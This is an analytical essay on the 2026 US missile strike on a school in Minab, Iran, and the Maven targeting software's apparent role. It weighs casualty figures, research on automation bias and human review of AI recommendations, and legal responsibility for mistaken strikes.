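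Staff then fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

At least two other checks, vetting and a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, could have brought in new evidence. Vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist in the Defense Department examined the site before the launch.

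The strike came on the morning of Saturday, February 28, while classes were in session. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, and estimates that between 170 and 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It reports that three missiles struck the compound, whereas a United Nations fact-finding mission and Torpey both count two at the school. Both counts could be correct if the third missile landed elsewhere in the compound.

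### How many people died

Early counts came mostly from Iranian officials and media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, cites Iranian state media reports of at least 175 deaths. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165. Later counts had more evidence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the United Nations figures. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the monitoring group spent months identifying victims by name from public information.

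| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in March | At least 175 |
| Michigan Public, in March | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports | 182, including 168 children |
| United Nations communication, in July | At least 168, not a final count |
| United Nations fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | 157 named, including 123 children; total between 157 and 168 |

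Airwars' count of 157 deaths is the firmest minimum because each victim is named. The 34 adults include 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The fact-finding mission reports identical figures, but the two groups may have reached them independently or used the same list.

The number 168 appears in the table both as a total and as a count of children. Someone may have mistaken one for the other, which would explain much of the gap between 182 and 157.

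### What the evidence covers

There is strong public evidence for the school's history and for the strike. The satellite images are public, as was the school's online presence. The New York Times (2026) gathered satellite imagery, social media posts and verified videos indicating that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. American investigators preliminarily found in March that the United States was responsible.

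The evidence for what happened inside the US military is much weaker. The reports of the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and Maven's recommendation all come from unnamed sources describing records that the public cannot see. Several outlets have published consistent accounts, but this strengthens the evidence only if they have different sources, just as two reviewers need different records to provide independent checks.

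Within hours of the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, some people at the Pentagon already knew that American forces were responsible. An AP reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site. In March, President Trump blamed Iran. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted anyone could reach a conclusive answer.

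Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July the Pentagon had not asked for it. CNN's sources said that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment like the one the agency wrote after earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. But another official said that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough investigation.

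The delay could have kept lessons from reaching the staff who planned later strikes. Central Command limited the inquiry's interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, perhaps from entries that were just as old.

A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date by October 23, according to EconoTimes, and no release had been reported by early December. The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

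### Did Maven choose the school?

In March, officials mostly blamed people for the strike. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, pointed to the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, probably taken from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets instead. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error.

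Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for Maven. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command personnel had relied on the software too much. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

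Much of both accounts can be true. People wrote the label, let it go out of date and failed to pass on the correction. Maven could then have put the mislabeled site on the first day's list. The accounts conflict mainly over whether AI had any part in selecting a fixed site that planners already knew about. Bloomberg's sources are better evidence on that point because they were involved in the review, whereas Albergotti's often described how the military would normally handle such a target. But an officer who might be held responsible has a reason to blame a contractor's software, and Palantir has a reason to blame the government's data.

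What "recommended" means also matters, but the published accounts do not explain it. Maven may have sorted a list by criteria that planners had set, or it may have produced its own assessment of the site. The role of Claude, the language model then inside Maven, is equally uncertain. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

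The strike might have happened even without Maven. The label would have been just as wrong, and planners working by hand might have picked the same site, though they would have worked more slowly. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in the first 24 hours, planners without it might have struck about 100 targets instead of more than 1,000. A naval compound near the top of the list would still have been among them, but one further down would have been left until later, and someone might have checked it in the meantime. Nobody has published the site's position on the list, so Maven's contribution could have been negligible or decisive.

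David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision. It is harder to tell whether that person's approval was affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer analysis of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible if someone has set up the software to run such checks. Palantir added functions like these to Maven after the strike, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. On the day of the strike, Maven apparently had the old label and no instructions to check it.

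### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, so it cannot show whether strikes involving AI harm civilians more often than other strikes. Airwars looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The results appeared in November 2026 in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* and, with The Intercept, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

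The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. It covers strikes that Airwars documented and attributed to US forces, and it uses the minimum number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
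| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

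The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by roughly six percentage points, but this increase could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and with numbers this small, the increase has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

American policy also changed shortly before Maven arrived. Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Looser rules alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

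Maven may also have contributed, since one of its purposes was to help the military find more targets. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not tell which strikes involved Maven, and some of the 153 may be unrelated to it.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion but do not rule out a benefit, because the policy changes that could explain the rise in civilian deaths could also hide an improvement. If Maven prevented some mistakes while looser rules caused more, civilian deaths would still have risen.

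A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. The Pentagon is best placed to run it because it can see records of which strikes used the software.

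## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

The safety argument for oversight depends on reviewers catching a worthwhile share of the software's errors. A person apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, but one failure does not show how often reviewers succeed. Researchers have studied this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. They have found that some people trust machines too much and others too little.

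### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on a machine's bad advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a mislabeled building. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a school beside a target because the screen doesn't show it. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

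A fair test of human review has to count both the bad recommendations reviewers accept and the good ones they refuse. A reviewer who refused every recommendation would never approve a bad one, but would also make the software useless.

Errors of omission are harder to study because the experimenter has to leave something out and see whether anyone looks for it. Asking reviewers for approval may encourage these errors, since it directs their attention to what the software has proposed. The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission, so they cannot show how often a reviewer would notice a missing option or an unmarked school.

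### Redirecting a missile

When the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, it needed to know how much help the software should give them. Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 64 engineering students in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. Each student had to choose a missile to send to a newly discovered target. A printed table showed which missiles could reach it, which targets they were already assigned to and how much time was left to redirect each one.

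The students did the task twice, once with the plain table and once with symbols that ranked the three best missiles. For half of them, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence that the students had.

The ranking made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. They usually chose the right missile when the ranking was correct, and made more mistakes when it was wrong. They decided just as quickly when it was wrong, which suggests that many did not stop to resolve the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain caution that their test of accuracy does not establish cause and effect. The participants were also students working on paper, although all had passed a quiz on reading the table.

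Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the next prototype. The software would still rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, but the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. Maven's tasking tool, by contrast, shows the user a ranked list.

People also turn to software more when they have less time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, most of them connected with MIT, five minutes to pair missiles with missions. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would use the automatic matching tool, although with so few people the true increase could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 3.4-fold.

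The planners' scores did not fall significantly under time pressure, perhaps because the tool made up for the lost time. The best score under pressure came from someone who used the tool as decision support should be used, trusting the algorithm and accepting its plan, then changing the assignment of two missiles. But the tool always produced plans that met the fixed requirements, so the experiment could not test whether hurried planners would have noticed a dangerous plan.

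### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with partly hidden pictures and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

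People with some knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after receiving AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, these figures do not measure mistakes, because switching was sometimes the right choice.

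In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

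The cadets' result is encouraging, but it leaves out errors that go uncorrected because the reviewer has already made the same mistake as the software and has no reason to object. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, about 23 percent of the AI's wrong answers would have matched their own. Adding the 8 percent in which cadets changed a correct answer brings the share of AI errors left uncorrected to about 31 percent. For the civilians, who got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, the same rough calculation gives 66 percent. Much of the cadets' advantage as reviewers would therefore have come from being better at identifying aircraft.

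Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates people's distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The advice was correct in only about half of these rounds, so both groups would have had to reject correct advice more than eight times out of ten to reach 45 percent.

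The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said testing was still under way. In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct, although it is normally sensible to trust a tested adviser more. How safe it is to rely on such assurances depends on the quality of the testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice, although they did not test this directly. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared Airbus and Boeing and found that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

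People can also be swayed by bad advice when deciding whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified people as enemies or civilians and then heard a robot's random opinion. The robot's feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying an enemy, so bad advice was less likely to cause an attack than to prevent one.

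In all these identification experiments, people gave their own answer before receiving advice. An officer who reviews a target list usually sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion. The experiments may therefore make human review look better than it is in practice.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment much closer to military use, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation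 bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the difference between human and machine sources disappeared.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of targets from human analysts and 70 percent from software. If the extra refusals fall equally on good and bad targets, the officers are more cautious with the software but no better at telling good targets from bad. More detailed information could raise approval of bad targets as well as good ones. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

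The study's abstract also appeared in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One reader there wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, and pointed out that the result fits poorly with reports about Lavender, the system Israel reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza.

### Twenty seconds for each target

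The reports about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, relays their account. At one point the system had identified 37,000 potential targets, most of them suspected junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and having "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers used the 20 seconds only to check that the target was male, since the two groups do not recruit women.

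Such a check can catch one kind of error. If the software confused a male teacher with a militant, the teacher would pass.

The Israeli military denied the account in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander could follow that principle and still decide in 20 seconds.

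Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted before a strike. If they are right, the reviewers may have applied the rules properly, and the main problem would have been how much uncertainty those rules allowed.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Testimony from six anonymous officers cannot show how common the practice was, and the military has a reason to deny it. Both accounts could be partly true if units worked differently or if reviews became shorter as the campaign went on. The experiment does not settle the dispute either, because a soldier who considers a few strikes carefully in a study may not do so after reviewing dozens of targets in a day.

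### When a person improves the result

Research outside the military gives a clearer idea of when human review helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

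To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varies. A positive number means that people and AI together did better than the alternative:

| Humans and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The human alone, when the human was better | +0.46 |
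| The AI alone, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination outperformed the AI alone only when people were better than the AI at the task to begin with. One set of experiments used the same software design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the software.

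An experienced image analyst could be a valuable check on a program trained without images of snow. But less than half of the DASH-3 crews' plans were viable, so those crews would probably have been poor reviewers of the best tool's plans. As software improves, fewer people will be good enough to correct it, and those people may lose their skills if they spend their time approving its output.

However, these experiments measured average performance, which can hide the benefit of preventing the worst errors. For example, a reviewer who wrongly changes four harmless weapon pairings and stops one strike on a hospital lowers overall accuracy but prevents the most serious mistake. The participants also included many students and online workers doing tasks with little at stake, so the averages may not apply to trained officers.

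Giving reviewers more information may not help them catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a civilian study, wrong advice misled people with prior AI experience in 32.3 percent of cases and people without it in 40.2 percent. Explanations persuaded some participants to switch to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3 percent of cases) as when it was right (76.7 percent).

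### A thousand recommendations an hour

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. Maven can reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided these among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation, or 36 seconds if two people had to check every target.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the same 20 people could handle 120 recommendations an hour, and reviewing all 1,000 in that hour would take 167 people. The extra reviewers would use up much of the labor that the software was meant to save. Commanders can assign them anyway, slow down, or accept a review that takes about a minute.

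A second illustration shows what an imperfect review achieves. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewers catch half of the errors but also refuse 5 percent of the good recommendations:

- 15 errors are caught and 15 pass.
- About 48 of the 970 good options are lost.
- The share of approved recommendations that are wrong falls from 3 percent to 1.6 percent.

The review halves the number of bad strikes, but about three of every four refusals are mistakes, so an officer who keeps refusing targets may come under pressure to refuse less often.

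Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $f$ the share of good recommendations that they refuse. The number of good options lost for each error caught is:

$$\frac{f(1-e)}{c\,e} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.97}{0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 3.2$$

Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the check is worth having if a bad strike does more than 3.2 times as much harm as losing a good option. Striking a school is easily that much worse than losing the option to strike a warehouse that the force can attack tomorrow.

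Better software makes the trade-off worse. If only 3 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewers perform as before, they lose about 33 good options for each error they catch. They may also become less alert and miss more of the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

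These calculations assume that refusals are final and that every error is equally easy to spot. They also leave out errors of omission, because a target or warning that never reached the list is not among the 1,000.

### When there is no time to ask

Missile defense is the best case for removing human approval. If a missile traveling at 900 meters per second appeared on a ship's radar 27 kilometers away, it would arrive in 30 seconds. A reviewer who took 72 seconds would decide 42 seconds after it hit. If 100 missiles arrived and the reviewer wrongly refused to intercept 5 percent of them, five would get through unchallenged, and nobody could correct those refusals later.

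Firing an interceptor by mistake often wastes only the interceptor, but failing to stop a real attack can sink the ship. Under these conditions, requiring approval for every shot could kill the people the rule is meant to protect.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) points out that automated air defenses work only within narrow limits that people set in advance. A crew might limit automatic fire to fast objects approaching from one direction and turn it on only when an attack is likely. Human judgment still matters, but people exercise it before a missile appears.

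Human review can fail when a friendly aircraft seems to fit the description of a threat. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human failures also contributed, because established practice favored the automated settings.

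The Patriot crews' organization had taught them to rely on the machine, so blaming only the individual operators would miss much of the cause. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues more generally that the main risks of military AI do not lie in the technology itself. A CNAS report on the Patriot (2017) notes that armed forces' long experience with nearly autonomous air defense "has not all been positive".

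The Patriot accidents show that "missile defense" is too broad a category to exempt from human approval, though they do not show that people should approve every interception. Automatic fire is easier to justify over open sea, with no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, than in airspace that allied pilots are using. The time available also varies, since a crew may have minutes to identify one distant object but only seconds to respond to another.

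### People make mistakes of their own

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one.

A defender of automation can fairly say that the human was the weak part of the system. Ramos (2026) gives a similar example from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

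These cases show that agreement among people is not enough, and that a person should not be free to ignore a machine's warning. But letting software block a shot is different from letting it fire on its own. On Kahn and colleagues' account, the airliner would have survived if the Vincennes had needed both the crew and Aegis to agree before firing. Ramos similarly suggests that software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. Ramos still wants a person to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

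If the person and the software must agree before firing, either one can block a necessary shot. That risk may be too high when a missile is 30 seconds away, but it is usually much lower when a staff is planning to bomb a building.

### A building can wait

Waiting can also lead to deaths in a planned campaign. On the first day of a war, an enemy's missile launchers may fire at cities or bases within hours. If the staff spends a week checking the target list, enemy commanders may scatter, aircraft may leave their airfields, and a surprise attack loses much of its value. If one side reviews every target for ten minutes while the other acts in seconds, the slower side may lose soldiers and equipment that it could have saved.

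This is a good reason to review urgent targets first, but a weak reason to review every target quickly. A mobile launcher preparing to fire may be gone in ten minutes, while a barracks, bridge or naval compound will still be there. Delaying a strike on the compound may give the enemy time to empty it, which reduces the military gain, but a commander can weigh that loss against the chance that the site is now a school.

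Much of the checking on fixed sites can also happen before a war begins. The sources who said the Minab base came from an American target list also said the list took decades to compile. A staff that has years to check a building cannot blame the enemy's speed if it leaves the work until the day of the strike. New evidence may still appear at the last moment, but looking for changes since the last check takes less time than compiling a new file.

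Faster targeting can also increase destruction even if human review is accurate. International humanitarian law does not require armed forces to attack every lawful military target. Shereshevsky argues that limited capacity has helped restrain destruction because staffs could not find and strike everything the law allowed. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* gives an example in which people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while software might generate 50 a day.

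Even if reviewers rejected every unlawful target, the force could cause far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies without the software would hold back in a bitter urban war. A commander may also have good reason to strike more targets if doing so would end the fighting sooner. But a faster approval process makes it easier to attack the next target on the list without first asking whether the attack would help.

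### Approval as a formality

When reviewers have almost no time and nearly always agree, their approval adds delay and can reassure commanders and the public that someone has checked a target when nobody really has. Removing the reviewers might then seem more honest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". Witnesses raised the same concern on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). They said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

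A person can approve a strike without having any useful control over the decision. An officer who sees only a label and a ranking, and has 72 seconds before the next target, has the authority to refuse but little information to justify refusing. Requiring a second button press or signature would not help.

Ineffective human review does not make the software safe enough to act alone. Removing the reviewer saves time but leaves every software error in place, including those that testing missed. If reviewers cannot properly check 1,000 recommendations an hour, commanders can have them review fewer, add staff or restrict the software to targets where mistakes do less harm. Automatic action needs separate evidence that it causes less harm than the available alternatives, as it may against an incoming missile.

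Summers reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Western militaries cannot target at machine speed under their present model of oversight and should redesign it. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike may still anger an ally or turn a local community against the force. A reviewer who has barely enough time to confirm that a building is military has no time to consider these effects.

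## Who answers for a mistaken strike

An officer with about a minute for each target may be unable to tell that a site labeled as a naval base is really a school, yet the missile flies because that officer approved it. Whether the officer is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility, because each kind has its own test:

| | Who answers | What has to be true | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
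| War crime | An individual | The person acted with intent or knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish | Prison |
| Dereliction of duty | A member of the armed forces | The person culpably neglected a duty | Anything from a reprimand to prison |
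| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke international law | A duty to stop, pay compensation and prevent a repeat |
| Moral blame | Anyone involved | The person could have known better and acted differently | Criticism, guilt, loss of trust |

Command responsibility can make the people who chose the software liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. If a planner honestly believed that the school was a naval base, the planner probably committed no war crime, and software can't commit one, so there was none for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander could still be guilty because of their own orders.

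### Duties before an attack

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 applies to anyone who plans or decides on an attack, so it covers the staff who build a target list as well as the officer who approves it. They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum
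- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain
- call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

Article 52 adds that when attackers doubt whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, they must presume that it is not.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. But the core duties of precaution still bind those states as customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions, although it disputes some details.

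"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Software can raise that standard. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new satellite images, a staff with 1,000 targets can argue that it has no time to check them all. That argument is much weaker if a program can compare them in seconds. Lack of time is also a poor excuse if the attacker chose the date of the attack and the number of targets.

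The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The 2019 note about the school in Minab was in a tool the planners could not see, which may excuse an individual planner. The state would find it harder to use the same excuse, since it had the information and failed to pass it on. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Amnesty International concluded US forces had not taken feasible precautions. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calling the strike a mistake does not excuse it, because failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself break the law.

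The choice of weapon can also make an attack unlawful. On the same day as the Minab strike, missiles that scatter tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 civilians. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran judged the attack disproportionate because the attackers chose a wide-area weapon, according to Rona (2026) in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. Weapon-pairing software recommends which weapon to use against a target, though no public evidence shows that it did so here.

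### Does a legal review cover the software?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but states have not agreed on whether a program that recommends missiles needs one.

The argument against requiring legal review of such a program is that it harms nobody by itself. If every tool that informs an attack counted, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts and spreadsheets. But software that ranks targets and assigns weapons changes how a force fights, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a "method of warfare". Klonowska's *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022) argues for including decision support. A sensible rule would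 be to review programs that recommend what to attack, or with what, but not those that only display the positions of friendly units.

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but it has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. It faces the same question about which software to review.

Even a state that reviewed its decision-support software would probably approve most of it, because a program that sometimes gives bad advice can still be used lawfully. The reviewing lawyers would need to know how often and in what circumstances the program is wrong before they could set useful conditions on its use. Published tests rarely include this information, and a major update can make it out of date.

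### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge. An officer who carelessly but honestly mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack a school. Some courts have required less. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one, but not a negligent one.

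An officer who approves a recommended strike is reckless if they saw a warning that the target's file was badly out of date and realized that the site might now be civilian. The officer is at most negligent if they would have seen the warning by opening the file but did not open it. If there was no warning to find and no other reason for doubt, the officer may have done nothing wrong.

Large numbers of targets create a harder case. Suppose that a commander approves 400 recommendations and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The commander can reasonably believe that any particular target is lawful. But the chance that at least one is wrong is:

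$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 0.98$$

A commander who approves a list of about 400 targets, each with a 99 percent chance of being lawful, is almost certain to attack at least one unlawful target, without knowing which one it will be. A criminal court would normally examine each attack separately, and a strike on a target that was 99 percent likely to be lawful looks like an honest mistake. The duty to take precautions deals with this problem better, because a commander who expects about four mistakes in the list has a good reason to look for them before anyone fires.

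Military law can also punish carelessness. *Minab revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes a passage from Just Security's legal analysis of Minab in which Orenstein argues that Article 92 of the American military code is a more realistic route to individual accountability than the Rome Statute. Under Article 92, which covers dereliction of duty, a prosecutor would have to show that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

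### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked whether some machines could leave nobody to blame at all. Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), made the argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow applied a version of it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
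2. A person can fairly answer for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it.
3. Nobody can predict and control a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets. Its programmers gave up exact control when they let it learn, and the officer who deploys it does not choose the target. The machine cannot answer either, because it cannot suffer a punishment.
4. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths, and an army may not use the weapon.

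The opening premise is too strong if it applies to every death. A bomb with a hidden defect may hit a house even though everyone involved took proper care, and few people conclude that armies may never use bombs. A weaker version, that an army should not organize its decisions so that nobody has to answer for mistakes it could have predicted, is more convincing.

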